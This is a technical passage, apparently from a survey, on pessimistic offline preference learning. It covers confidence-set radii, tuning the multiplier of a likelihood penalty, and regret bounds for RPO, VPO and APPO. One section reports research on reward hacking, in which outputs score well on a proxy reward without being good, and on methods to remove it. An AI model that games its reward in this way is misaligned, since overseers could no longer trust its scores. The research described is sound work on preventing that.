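The right-hand side has no unknown constant. For an ensemble of K reward models with equal weights, it is at most log(K/δ), or 4.1 for three models and δ = 0.05.

Statisticians more often use Wilks's theorem. In a regular model with k free parameters, twice the excess loss of the true parameters approaches a χ² distribution with k degrees of freedom as the data accumulate. The 95% radius, half the distribution's 95th percentile, is 1.92 for one parameter and 9.15 for ten.

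The table compares these radii for one pair of responses, where response a won 70% of n comparisons and the reward difference lies between −3 and 3. It also includes Chernoff's inequality, which gives log(2/δ) but covers only one pair.

| Basis of the 95% radius | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilks's theorem | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Chernoff's inequality | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
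| Average over the class | 4.22 | 5.39 | 6.54 |
| Bracket count | 6.94 | 9.20 | 11.50 |

Only the radius from Wilks's theorem is approximate, and the approximation may be poor for ten comparisons. The other three radii hold for any n. The worst-case value falls roughly in proportion to √ζ, so at n = 1,000 the deduction using the bracket-count radius is about 2.4 times the deduction using the Wilks radius.

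### Many parameters

The figure of 1.92 applies to a single number, such as the relative value of one policy that a developer fixes before looking at the data. The lowest value over C(1.92) is then the lower end of an approximate 95% interval for that policy's relative value, even if the reward function has many parameters.

But the learner uses the same data to choose among many policies, so it may pick one whose estimated value is too high by chance. To cover every policy at once, the set has to contain the whole reward function. With ten parameters, a set of radius 1.92 contains it only about 5% of the time.

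The experiment by Latham and Moharrami on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset uses about 74,000 training comparisons and a linear reward on 768 text features. Wilks's theorem would give a radius of about 417. For features of length at most R and weights of length at most B, a standard covering argument bounds log 𝒩(1/N) by d·log(1 + 4BRN). Here R is 1 and the longer of the two fitted weight vectors has length 116, so the radius from the bracket count is about 13,300. This radius allows an average excess loss of 0.18 per comparison, while a reward function that rates all responses equally has a total loss of 0.69 per comparison.

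In an appendix, Latham and Moharrami derive a confidence set with explicit constants for linear Bradley–Terry rewards. The set is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights, not a likelihood-ratio set. For a single pair with 1,000 comparisons and reward differences of at most 3, it bounds the true difference to within 2.56 of the estimate. The interval from Wilks's theorem is ±0.14 when a won 70% of the comparisons. Part of the gap arises because the ellipsoid covers two reward functions at once, but most of it comes from using a general tail inequality and the smallest possible curvature of the loss instead of the fitted curvature. In the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment, the weights have length 116, which makes the inverse of the smallest curvature about e^232 and the bound uninformative.

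Large neural reward models cause further problems. Wilks's theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow and that different parameters give different predictions. A network can compute the same function with many different weights, and it often has more weights than there are comparisons. If it fits every comparison almost perfectly, L(r̂) is close to zero, and the excess loss of the true reward is nearly its entire loss. That loss is about 37,000 if the true preference probability is 0.7 in each of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs. Rating all responses equally gives a loss of about 42,000, so a set large enough to contain the true reward excludes little.

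A bracket count is still valid for a network with bounded weights, but the usual bounds on log 𝒩 grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. With billions of weights and 61,000 pairs, the resulting radius is so large that the confidence set includes the reward function that rates everything equally. All of these methods also assume that the true reward belongs to the class. Latham and Moharrami note that an error bound for a misspecified class has to include an approximation error, which more preference data may not remove. For a large network, ζ is therefore a tuning parameter, and a developer should not attach a confidence level such as 95% to it.

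### What the multiplier depends on

For linear rewards and the quadratic approximation, the slope of the value curve gave λ* = s_π/√(2Nζ). The same formula is easier to interpret in the form

λ* = (s_π/√N)/√(2ζ).

The numerator s_π/√N is the standard error of the policy's estimated relative value. At ζ = 1.92 the denominator is 1.96, so the multiplier is the standard error divided by 1.96. The worst-case value is then 1.96 standard errors below the estimate.

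If new comparisons resemble the old ones, s_π stays about the same, so the multiplier shrinks in proportion to 1/√N when ζ is fixed, and slightly faster when ζ grows with N. For the single pair, the bracket-count radius rises from 11.5 at 1,000 comparisons to 18.4 at a million. The multiplier therefore falls by a factor of 40, compared with 32 for a fixed radius.

The 1/√N rule fails if the new comparisons provide no information about the difference between a policy and the baseline. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 comparisons provide such information. Adding 60,000 comparisons on unrelated prompts does not change the standard error, because H shrinks in the relevant direction as fast as N grows, so the correct multiplier stays the same. A developer who follows the 1/√N schedule would divide the coefficient by 7.8 and so multiply the implied radius by 61. The total number of comparisons is a poor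 guide to λ when a dataset covers many topics unevenly.

The multiplier also depends on the covariance of the data. If the fitted probability rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the curvature p(1 − p) falls from 0.21 to 0.0475, and the multiplier for a single pair roughly doubles.

The multiplier λ* depends on the policy. If the policy's average features move away from the baseline's in a fixed direction, λ* grows in proportion to the distance.

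### A closed form for ellipsoids

With an ellipsoidal confidence set, a developer can recompute the multiplier for each new policy without a search. AdvPO does this for the last layer of a reward network. Its multiplier is λ* = √(gᵀM⁻¹g)/b, which makes the adversary's shift of the weights, M⁻¹g/λ*, exactly reach the edge of the ellipsoid of radius b.

The method computes the inverse of the data matrix M once and estimates the feature difference g from the current policy's responses. It then subtracts e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹g/λ* from the estimated reward of each response y, where e(x, y) is the response's last-layer feature vector. The method doesn't evaluate the preference loss.

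The developer still has to choose b. In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the conference version of the AdvPO paper, Zhang, Ton and colleagues justify the ellipsoid with a theorem about infinitely wide networks. The theorem bounds the error of a predicted reward by b√(eᵀM⁻¹e) plus a constant, but they say only that b depends on the dataset and the failure probability. They drop the constant because it is the same for every response and so does not affect comparisons of uncertainty. The ellipsoid therefore represents uncertainty about the last layer but not errors in the features.

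There is no fixed conversion from b to ζ, because M uses single responses rather than feature differences. If M used feature differences and all fitted probabilities were near 0.7, ζ = 2 would correspond to b ≈ 4.4.

### Bisection on the implied radius

Without an ellipsoid, a developer can search for the multiplier. A larger coefficient never has a larger implied radius for a fixed policy, so bisection works:

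1. Find a coefficient whose implied radius is below ζ and another whose implied radius is above it. If the policy's relative value cannot vary by more than D over the class, any coefficient above D/ζ is large enough for the first.
2. Solve the penalized problem at the midpoint and compute the excess loss of the solution.
3. If the excess loss is above ζ, replace the smaller coefficient with the midpoint. Otherwise, replace the larger one.
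4. Repeat until the two coefficients are close.

The quadratic approximation suggests a faster update. Since the implied radius is proportional to 1/λ², one can multiply λ by the square root of the implied radius divided by ζ. For a single pair with 70 wins in 100 comparisons and a target of ζ = 2, starting from λ = 1 gives:

| Coefficient | Implied radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 |
| 0.108 | 1.85 |
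| 0.104 | 1.99 |

Ordinary bisection between 0 and 2 takes nine solutions to get within 3% of the target. The faster update can overshoot when the quadratic approximation is poor, so it is safer to keep the bisection interval and use the midpoint whenever an update falls outside it.

Latham and Moharrami also use bisection, to meet a minimum reward for a protected group. Their algorithm returns the end of the interval that satisfies the constraint, because a violation would harm the group. Here the constraint ΔL ≤ ζ restricts the adversary, so a developer who wants at least the intended pessimism should return the other end, the smaller coefficient, whose implied radius is at or above ζ.

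Each bisection step requires an accurate solution to the penalized problem and an accurate value of the loss. If the reward network has not converged, its excess loss may be on the wrong side of ζ, in which case the search discards the half of the interval that contains the multiplier.

### Measuring excess loss

The excess loss is a small difference between two large sums. With 61,000 comparisons and a radius of ζ = 2, it can be at most 0.000033 per comparison. If training stops while the average loss of r̂ is still 0.001 above its minimum, the total loss is too high by 61, about thirty times the radius. The measured excess loss of every other reward function is then too low by 61, and the search returns a coefficient that is far too small.

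The adversary may reveal this error by finding a reward function that fits better than r̂. The measured excess loss is then negative, and the developer should replace r̂ with the new function. If the adversary finds no such function, r̂ may still not be the best fit, since the adversary is also trying to lower the policy's value.

Small batches are too noisy for this measurement. One should compute the losses of r and r̂ on the same comparisons, because much of the noise is common to both. Near the best fit, the difference between the two losses on one comparison has a standard deviation of about √(2ζ/N). An estimate of the total from m randomly chosen comparisons therefore has a standard error of about

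√(2ζN/m).

For ζ = 2, N = 61,000 and m = 256, this error is 31, while the quantity to be measured is 2. Evaluating the losses of r and r̂ on separate batches would raise the error above 1,000. A full pass over the data removes the sampling error. It requires only forward passes through the reward network, but repeating it at every policy update would take a lot of compute.

### Dual ascent

Dual ascent adjusts the coefficient while the adversary is still learning. It raises λ when the excess loss is above ζ and lowers it otherwise:

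```
input: policy π, best fit r̂, radius ζ, step size η
r ← r̂
λ ← a positive starting value

repeat:
    take gradient steps on r to lower g_π(r) + λ·ΔL(r)
    excess ← L(r) − L(r̂), summed over all comparisons
    if excess < 0:
        r̂ ← r
        excess ← 0
    λ ← max(λ_min, λ + η·(excess − ζ))
until r and λ stop changing
```

The small positive floor λ_min keeps the data in the adversary's objective.

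The limit on the step size η depends on the multiplier λ*, which the developer doesn't know in advance. In the quadratic approximation, if the adversary solves its problem exactly in each round, each update near the solution multiplies the error in λ by 1 − 2ηζ/λ*. The method is then stable only if η is below λ*/ζ. If the adversary instead takes one small gradient step at the same time as each update of λ, the limit is half as large. For the pair with 100 comparisons, these limits are 0.052 and 0.026, and both shrink like 1/√N.

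Updating the logarithm of the coefficient avoids most of this tuning:

log λ ← log λ + η(excess/ζ − 1).

With an exact adversary, each update now multiplies the error near the solution by 1 − 2η, so any η between 0 and 1 is stable regardless of dataset size.

A duality gap causes oscillation that no step size can remove. Suppose dual ascent starts at λ = 0.45 with η = 0.1, using the earlier class of three reward functions and the target ζ = 1. The adversary picks r₂, whose excess loss is 2, so λ rises to 0.55. The adversary then picks r̂, λ falls back to 0.45, and the cycle repeats. A smaller step keeps λ closer to 0.5, but the reward function still switches between r̂ and r₂, even though the average excess loss meets the target.

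Bisection makes the gap easier to recognize because the two coefficients approach 0.5 while their implied radii stay at 0 and 2. If the solver is accurate and the implied radii do not approach each other, no coefficient gives the intended radius for that policy.

### Adaptive multipliers in constrained preference optimization

Recent work on constrained preference optimization uses similar updates, but it constrains the expected score of the policy's responses, such as safety or helpfulness, rather than how badly a reward function may fit the comparisons. Its results are therefore evidence about the update rules but not about likelihood confidence sets.

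Latham and Moharrami give the strongest guarantee for a simple update. They assume the learner can compute the best policy for each multiplier exactly, which a KL penalty makes possible when there are few candidate responses. With a suitable step size, the multiplier then approaches its solution from one side without oscillating. After T steps, the constraint violation is at most ε₂ + L̂R/(T + 1). Here ε₂ is the error in the estimated reward, which more steps do not reduce, L̂ measures how quickly the constraint value changes with the multiplier, and R is an upper limit on the multiplier.

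In the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment, the policy chose between two given responses to each prompt and had to close 70% of the gap in estimated helpfulness between the reference policy and the most helpful choices. The reference policy fell short of this threshold by 0.239 on the training data. After 1,000 steps, the shortfall was 0.0006 on the training data and zero on the test data, and the safety score also improved. These figures come from the same fitted reward model that the algorithm optimized, so they show that the solver worked but not that the responses were helpful enough.

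The experiment also used a heuristic step size and an averaged multiplier, which the theorem does not cover. With the crude value L̂ = B²/η, where η = 0.3 is now the KL weight, the theorem would give a loose bound of about 4,500 on the optimization error after 1,000 steps. A sharper L̂ could give a much smaller bound.

Solving exactly for each multiplier is rarely feasible when training a large language model. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) study updates that change the policy and the multiplier together. They point out that these updates can circle the solution even in simple problems, so that only the average over training approaches it. Since developers deploy the final model rather than an average, they add a prediction of the next gradient to each update. They prove that the last policy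 and multiplier converge at a geometric rate for policies that can assign any probabilities to responses. For policies with limited parameters and inexact updates, they prove convergence to a neighborhood of the solution.

The small example has two responses and a constraint that allows the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. With a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the ordinary updates oscillate and the predictive ones converge. This difference is largely due to the step size. A linear approximation around the solution shows that, if the policy and multiplier update simultaneously, the ordinary method is also stable when the multiplier's step size is below about 0.24.

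Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts, using step sizes chosen to make the ordinary method unstable. The predictive method satisfied the safety constraint and kept competitive rewards, while the ordinary method ended with worse safety scores. These results support the claim that the predictive method is robust to large steps, but they don't show whether it would beat a well-tuned ordinary method.

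In the language-model experiment, the correction updates log λ using 2g_t − g_(t−1) instead of the multiplier's current gradient g_t. A developer could do the same with excess loss. However, if the errors in successive measurements are independent, this combination multiplies the standard deviation of the error by √5, or about 2.2. This is a serious problem for likelihood constraints, where a batch of 256 comparisons already has an error many times the radius.

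Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare an adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight. They reconstruct the reward that a trained model appears to follow and separate out the features that contribute most to reward hacking, in which outputs score well without being good. One of their methods subtracts the hacking part of the reward with a fixed weight. Another limits the expected value of that part and adjusts a multiplier to enforce the limit.

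| Measure | Fixed weight | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Proxy reward minus true reward | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Win rate at equal length | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 8.2% | 8.8% |

The differences are small and do not consistently favor either method. Beigi and colleagues argue that the adaptive version removes the need to tune the weight by hand. The developer still has to choose the limit, which Beigi and colleagues typically set at 10–20% of the original hacking contribution. That limit can be interpreted directly in terms of the model's behavior, but a radius on excess loss has no equally clear meaning for a large reward network. Holding ζ at a chosen value with an adaptive multiplier therefore does not show that the value was a good one.

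## What a fixed coefficient costs in the guarantees

RPO, VPO and APPO (Kang and Oh's algorithm) each apply a single coefficient to all the policies the learner considers. Their theorems bound the regret, which is the true value of a comparator policy minus the true value of the returned policy. The comparator can be any policy, and the learner need not know which. A useful bound is small for every comparator that the data cover well.

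### A regret bound in three steps

Let r_true be the true reward, π̂ the policy that solves the penalized problem, and π a comparator with coverage norm s. The penalized score of π is W(π), the minimum over r of g_π(r) + λΔL(r). We assume the confidence set of radius ζ contains r_true, and we use the quadratic approximation for linear rewards.

1. The adversary could have chosen r_true against π̂, so W(π̂) ≤ g_π̂(r_true) + λζ.
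2. The learner preferred π̂ to π, so W(π̂) ≥ W(π) = g_π(r̂) − s²/(2λN).
3. Since r_true lies in C(ζ), the estimated value of the comparator satisfies g_π(r̂) ≥ g_π(r_true) − s√(2ζ/N).

Combining the three lines gives

regret ≤ s√(2ζ/N) + s²/(2λN) + λζ.

The first term is the error in the comparator's estimated value, and λ has no effect on it. The second is the amount the penalized score deducts from the comparator. The third is the maximum amount by which the score can overstate the true value of π̂. If the objective includes a KL term with weight β, the bound gains β·KL(π‖π_ref).

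Only the formulas for W(π) and for the error in step 3 use the quadratic approximation. The inequalities W(π̂) ≤ g_π̂(r_true) + λζ and W(π̂) ≥ W(π) hold for any reward class. A duality gap can therefore increase the comparator's deduction but does not invalidate the argument.

The sum of the last two terms is smallest at λ = s/√(2Nζ), which is the comparator's multiplier λ*. Each term then equals half of s√(2ζ/N), so the whole bound is 2s√(2ζ/N). With this coefficient, the penalty's guarantee is as strong as a hard limit's. The worst-case value of the hard limit's policy is at least the worst-case value of π, which is at most 2s√(2ζ/N) below the true value of π.

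If λ = kλ*, the last two terms add up to

(k + 1/k)/2 · s√(2ζ/N).

| Error in the coefficient | Factor on the last two terms | Whole bound relative to the hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times too large or too small | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 4 times | 2.13 | 1.56 |
| 10 times | 5.05 | 3.03 |
| 100 times | 50 | 25.5 |

An error of a factor of two in the coefficient hardly matters, but confusing summed and averaged losses on UltraFeedback multiplies the last two terms by about 30,000. Coefficients that are too large and too small have the same effect in the formula, but for different reasons. A coefficient that is too small deducts so much from the comparator that the learner may reject it, while one that is too large applies so little pessimism that the learner may choose a policy with an inflated estimate.

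### No coefficient suits every comparator

Since λ* is proportional to s, a given coefficient is the best one only for comparators with norm s₀ = λ√(2Nζ). For a comparator with any other norm s, the bound becomes

(s + s₀)²/(2s₀) · √(2ζ/N).

The policy chosen under a hard limit satisfies the bound 2s√(2ζ/N) for all comparators at once, without any tuning to s. The earlier policies A and B, with norms 1 and 4, show the difference for N = 1,000 and ζ = 2:

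| Method | Regret bound against A | Regret bound against B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0.126 | 0.506 |
| λ = 0.0158, matched to A | 0.126 | 0.791 |
| λ = 0.0316 | 0.142 | 0.569 |
| λ = 0.0632, matched to B | 0.198 | 0.506 |

The compromise λ = 0.0316 is the geometric mean of the two matched coefficients, and both of its bounds are 12.5% above those of the hard limit. If the norms of the relevant comparators ranged over a factor of 100, the best compromise would triple the hard limit's bound at both ends of the range. Fixing λ therefore loosens the bound only slightly when the developer knows the norm to within a small factor.

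These are upper bounds, and actual regret can be much smaller, but the example also contains a real loss. B's estimated lead over A is 0.30. With orthogonal feature directions, the uncertainty in this lead at radius 2 is √(1² + 4²) × 0.0632 = 0.261, so B is better than A by at least 0.039 under every reward function in the confidence set. With λ = 0.0158, the penalized learner nevertheless picks A or, if it can mix the two, the mixture with 34% on B. That mixture is worse than B by 0.026 to 0.37, depending on the reward function in the set.

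The baseline has a norm of zero. The hard limit therefore bounds the returned policy's shortfall from the baseline at zero, while the penalty bounds it at λζ, which is 0.032 when λ = 0.0158. A fixed coefficient may thus return a policy slightly worse than the baseline.

### A sharper bound after training

The developer can say more once training has produced a policy. Suppose the penalized game has a saddle point, and let ζ* be the implied radius of π̂. Then W(π̂) equals the worst-case value of π̂ at radius ζ* plus λζ*, and no other policy has a higher worst-case value at that radius. The same argument now gives

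regret ≤ s√(2ζ/N) + s√(2ζ*/N) − λ(ζ* − ζ).

For a fixed ζ*, this bound is linear in s. It is never weaker than the first bound, because s√(2ζ*/N) − λζ* is at most s²/(2λN) for every ζ*. For the mixture with 34% on B, ζ* is 4.53, and the bound is 0.118 against A and 0.594 against B, compared with 0.126 and 0.791 before training.

If ζ* is at least ζ, the confidence set of radius ζ* contains the true reward, and the returned policy is at least as good as the baseline. A fixed coefficient can therefore give the same guarantee as a hard limit with a fixed radius, but ζ* depends on the returned policy, so it can't be known from the coefficient in advance.

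### FREEHAND's linear bound

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues covers the hard limit for general reward classes. It assumes that preferences follow a known link function, such as the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model, that the class contains the true reward, and that all rewards lie between 0 and r_max. With the radius ζ proportional to log(𝒩(1/N)/δ), the regret against a comparator is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

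Cκ√(c·log(𝒩(1/N)/δ)/N).

Here c is an unspecified constant, and κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the link function. For the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 3, κ is about 22. Each reward function in the class has an error in the comparator's relative value and a root-mean-square error in the reward differences of pairs like those in the data. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second across the class, or zero if no ratio is positive.

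The bound is linear in C, just as the hard limit's bound in the quadratic approximation is linear in s. For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues show that a version of C computed on the sample is at most a norm like s_π that uses the plain covariance of the feature differences instead of H. Since H weights each comparison by a curvature of at least 1/κ, s is at most √κ times that norm. The quadratic approximation therefore suggests a bound with a factor of √κ, where the theorem has κ. The extra factor of √κ, about 4.7 for rewards up to 3, comes from the proof and not from the choice between a limit and a penalty. The proof first converts likelihoods into differences between predicted probabilities, then divides by the smallest slope of the link function to recover reward differences.

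The linear dependence on C is close to the best possible. If the baseline is the distribution that Zhan and colleagues recommend, C is at most √C_tr, where C_tr is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the comparator and its probability in the data. Their Theorem 3 shows that, once N is large enough, every algorithm has expected regret at least of order √((C_tr − 1)/N) on some problem. So no method can improve much on √C_tr without further assumptions about the rewards.

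C_tr can be very large for long responses because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the comparator than in the data, the product is about 21,000 and its square root is 145. C can be far smaller when the reward class is restricted. Still, setting λ from a guess about coverage could easily make it wrong by a factor of 100.

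### Why RPO's bound contains a square

Theorem 5.3 of Liu and colleagues uses the same coverage coefficient for the penalized problem, but the bound grows like C² + 1. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a class that contains the true reward, and rewards between 0 and R. The class must also have a finite covering number 𝒩, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member to a given accuracy. The theorem sets

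η = √(24·log(𝒩/δ)/N)/(1 + e^R)² and β = 1/√N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most

√6·(1 + e^R)²·(C² + 1)·√(log(𝒩/δ))/(4√N) + KL(π‖π_ref)/√N.

The square comes from the choice of η. Before the proof substitutes a value for η, the bound is

C²η(1 + e^R)⁴/8 + 3·log(𝒩/δ)/(ηN) + β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Since λ = 1/(ηN), the first two terms correspond to s²/(2λN) and λζ. The theorem's η makes their sum as small as possible for C = 1. Dividing that η by C would replace C² + 1 with 2C, which is linear, but the developer would have to know C. The ratio of the two results is

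(C² + 1)/(2C) = (C + 1/C)/2,

which is exactly the mismatch factor for a coefficient that is C times too small. At C = 10, the theorem has a factor of 101 where a matched coefficient would give 20. A developer who guesses a value C₀ and divides the theorem's η by it gets C²/C₀ + C₀. The square is therefore the cost of fixing the coefficient without knowing the comparator's coverage. A better proof of the same kind would not remove it.

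The factor (1 + e^R)², on the other hand, is an artifact of the proof. The slope of the logistic function is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and the proof replaces each factor with its own smallest value, although the two cannot both be that small for the same z. The slope's exact minimum is larger by a factor of e^R, so for R = 3 the theorem uses 445 where 22 would suffice.

This changes the bound substantially. With 61,000 comparisons, R = 3, C = 1, δ = 0.05 and a covering number of 1, the smallest possible, the bound would be 3.8 before the KL term, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 3. Using the exact slope in both the proof and η would reduce it to 0.19.

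The same constant also enters η, where it changes what the method does. In this example, the theorem's η corresponds to λ ≈ 0.21. Suppose all 61,000 comparisons are between a and b, and a wins 70% of them. For the policy that always outputs a, with b as the baseline, C is 1 and s is 2.18. At a radius of 3, the policy's multiplier is 0.0036. The theorem's coefficient is 59 times as large and implies a radius of only 0.0009, so almost no pessimism remains. An overly conservative constant makes the method more pessimistic in a theorem about a hard limit, because it enlarges the confidence set, but less pessimistic in a theorem about a penalty, because it raises the coefficient.

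The choice β = 1/√N also differs from common practice. For 61,000 comparisons it gives β = 0.004, while Mei and colleagues used β = 0.1 for DPO in their language model experiments. If β stays at 0.1, the term 0.1·KL(π‖π_ref) in the regret bound does not shrink as the dataset grows.

### The learned policy in VPO's bound

VPO's theorem sets α = √N, so λ = 1/√N. In the quadratic approximation, this coefficient is best for comparators with a coverage norm of √(2ζ), and the regret bound for any comparator is

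(s + √(2ζ))²/(2√N).

At ζ = 2 the best-matched norm is 2, close to the 2.18 of the single pair. At ζ = 9.15, the 95% radius for ten parameters, the best-matched norm is 4.3. The schedule α = √N is therefore a reasonable default, but it is still a guess about the comparator.

Theorem 2 of Mei and colleagues looks quite different. It covers rewards that are linear in features of length at most 1, with weights of length at most B, and measures regret in KL-regularized value against the best policy for the true reward. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

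(C₁·‖φ_π‖ + C₂)/√N,

with C₁ = e^B(√(d + log(1/δ)) + κ_D) + B and C₂ = e^B·κ_D² + Bκ_D + 1.

Here d is the number of features, and ‖φ_π‖ is a coverage norm of the best policy's average features. The quantity κ_D, which is unrelated to FREEHAND's κ, is a similar norm for the policy that VPO returns, measured relative to the calibration policy. So the squared term in this theorem is the learned policy's norm, not the comparator's.

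This is a serious weakness if taken at face value. Nobody knows κ_D before training. If the learned policy moves in a direction that the data do not cover, κ_D can be of order √N, and the bound then grows with the size of the dataset. Pessimism is supposed to give a guarantee that requires good coverage only of the comparator, but this bound also depends on how well the data cover the learned policy.

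The κ_D² term turns out to come from a sign error in the proof. One step bounds how much the selected reward r* overstates the value of π̂. Since (π̂, r*) is a saddle point, this overstatement is at most

λ[L(r_true) − L(r*)].

The proof in Appendix B swaps the two losses, so it adds the excess loss of r* instead of subtracting it. With the correct sign, the overstatement is at most λΔL(r_true), and the κ_D² term is unnecessary.

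A product of the two policies' norms remains, because the distance between r* and r̂ depends on the coverage of π̂. The subtracted excess loss takes care of this as well. If ŝ is the coverage norm of π̂ in the quadratic approximation, the remaining terms are

s·ŝ/(λN) − ŝ²/(2λN) ≤ s²/(2λN).

The right-hand side contains only the comparator's norm, so VPO has the same kind of guarantee as the penalized problem in general, and a mismatched coefficient weakens it in the same way.

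Two other details of the theorem come from its proof. The proof does not subtract the calibration policy's features from those of the best policy, although doing so would not change the reward differences involved. The factor e^B should also be e^(2B), as it is in the paper's proof for online learning, because reward differences can reach 2B under the stated assumptions.

### Likelihood penalties without a multiplier

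The regret bound explains why Kang and Oh object to a likelihood penalty without a multiplier. Their loss is an average over the dataset, so omitting the multiplier is the same as setting λ = 1/N on the summed loss. The second term of the bound is then s²/2, which does not shrink no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

The learner can actually fail, so the problem is not just a weak bound. Suppose a wins 70% of N comparisons with b, the baseline always outputs b, and the learner outputs a with probability w. With λ = 1/N, the adversary chooses a reward under which a's predicted win rate is 0.7 − w, provided w is below 0.7. The learner raises w as long as this rate is above one half, so it stops at w = 0.2 and outputs the better response only 20% of the time, regardless of N. If the data reflect the true win rate, the regret is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68.

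A summed loss with a coefficient of 1 has the opposite problem. The second term becomes s²/(2N), which shrinks quickly, but the third is ζ, which does not shrink. For the bound to go to zero with ζ and s fixed, λ has to shrink to zero while λN grows without limit. The 1/√N schedules of RPO and VPO satisfy both conditions and balance the two terms. The objection therefore applies to penalties that omit the multiplier, not to likelihood penalties in general.

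### APPO's threshold on coverage

APPO's adversary minimizes g_π(r) + ΛE(r), where Λ is the coefficient Kang and Oh call λ. E(r) is the average absolute gap between the reward differences that r and r̂ assign to pairs of responses from the policy that collected the data.

The theory requires Λ to exceed C_TR, a bound on how many times more likely any trajectory is under the optimal policy than in the data. The reason is a simple inequality. If π is the optimal policy, then for every reward function r,

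g_π(r) ≥ g_π(r̂) − C_TR·E(r).

Adding ΛE(r) to both sides shows that the penalized objective is at least g_π(r̂) whenever Λ ≥ C_TR. When the adversary evaluates the optimal policy, it gains nothing by moving away from r̂, so this policy keeps its full estimated value. The three-step argument then gives

regret ≤ (C_TR + Λ)·E(r_true).

The last factor is the error of the fitted reward, which shrinks like 1/√M for M labeled comparisons. Λ can therefore stay constant as the dataset grows, unlike the coefficient of a likelihood penalty.

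Λ also acts as a threshold on coverage. Because the penalty is not squared, it grows in proportion to the distance from r̂, as does the adversary's gain. The adversary therefore either stays at r̂ or moves to the edge of the reward class, as in the earlier case of a single compared pair.

In the quadratic approximation, the two kinds of penalty are easy to compare by penalizing the distance √(2ΔL/N) in place of ΔL itself. The table gives regret bounds in units of √(2ζ/N), with both coefficients matched to a norm of 10:

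| Comparator's norm | Hard limit | Likelihood penalty | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.1 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.3 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 45 | depends on the edge of the class |

The distance penalty is worse for well-covered comparators and loses its guarantee above the threshold. With a likelihood penalty, the bound for the comparator with norm 20 is only 12.5% higher than with the hard limit. APPO's advantage is that its coefficient does not have to change with dataset size, but its guarantee depends more heavily on an upper estimate of coverage.

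### How much data APPO needs

APPO also deals with unknown transitions, meaning that the learner does not know how actions change the state of the environment. It uses M labeled comparisons to fit the reward and N unlabeled pairs of trajectories for the rest. In each of T rounds, it updates a value function, which predicts future reward, and then the policy. It returns the average of the T policies. With H steps per trajectory, returns of at most R and a set 𝒜 of actions, Theorem 4.1 guarantees a regret of at most ε if, up to constant factors,

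- M = C_TR²κ²H·log(|ℛ|/δ)/ε²;
- T = R²H²·log|𝒜|/ε²;
- N = R⁴H⁵·log|𝒜|·log(H|ℱ|/δ)/ε⁴, or R²H²·log(H|𝒫|/δ)/ε² if that is larger.

Here ℛ, ℱ and 𝒫 are the classes of reward functions, value functions and transition models. The theorem also assumes that these classes contain the functions the algorithm has to represent.

Halving the target regret therefore takes four times as many labels but up to sixteen times as many unlabeled pairs. The ε⁻⁴ comes from the repeated updates. One term of the regret bound scales as RH√(HT·log(H|ℱ|/δ)/N), so N has to grow like T/ε², and T grows like 1/ε². The version of FREEHAND for unknown transitions needs only about 1/ε² unlabeled trajectories, but it must search over confidence sets for both rewards and transitions, which Kang and Oh consider intractable. Unlabeled trajectories are usually much cheaper to collect than human judgements, so APPO's trade may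 be worthwhile.

Kang and Oh state that APPO's label requirement matches FREEHAND's, but only the dependence on ε matches when coverage is measured by the density ratio, as in their theorem. APPO then needs a number of labels proportional to C_TR², while FREEHAND's corresponding factor, C², is at most C_tr. For a ratio of 100, these factors are 10,000 and at most 100. They differ because an average absolute error can grow by the full density ratio from the data to the comparator, whereas a root-mean-square error grows by at most the square root of that ratio. Kang and Oh add in a footnote that their analysis also works with a ratio of reward errors similar to FREEHAND's, which can be much smaller than the density ratio.

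Part of the problem does not arise for language models, because the effect of choosing a token is known: the token is appended to the text. The rollout version of APPO can therefore sample responses from the current policy without a transition model.

### Pessimism with observed rewards

Researchers had already compared limits and penalties in offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. There the uncertain object is a value function, and fit is measured by the Bellman error, which is the difference between the predicted value of a state and the immediate reward plus the predicted value of the next state. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a constrained version, which evaluates each policy under the least favorable value function with a small Bellman error. The regret bound for the constrained version shrinks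 like 1/√N. The paper also proposes a regularized version that is easier to compute, but its regret bound shrinks more slowly.

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) later penalized the squared Bellman error with a fixed coefficient, and its bound shrinks like N^(−1/3). When the dataset grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000 samples, this bound falls by only a factor of 10, while a bound of order 1/√N falls by a factor of 32.

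A penalty does not have to cause this slowdown. In the preference problem, a coarser proof produces the same exponent. Suppose the relative value of a policy can vary by at most D over the reward class. The adversary then never accepts an excess loss above D/λ, because the penalty would exceed anything it could gain. Using only this fact, one can bound the comparator's deduction by s√(2D/(λN)), and the regret bound becomes

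s√(2ζ/N) + s√(2D/(λN)) + λζ.

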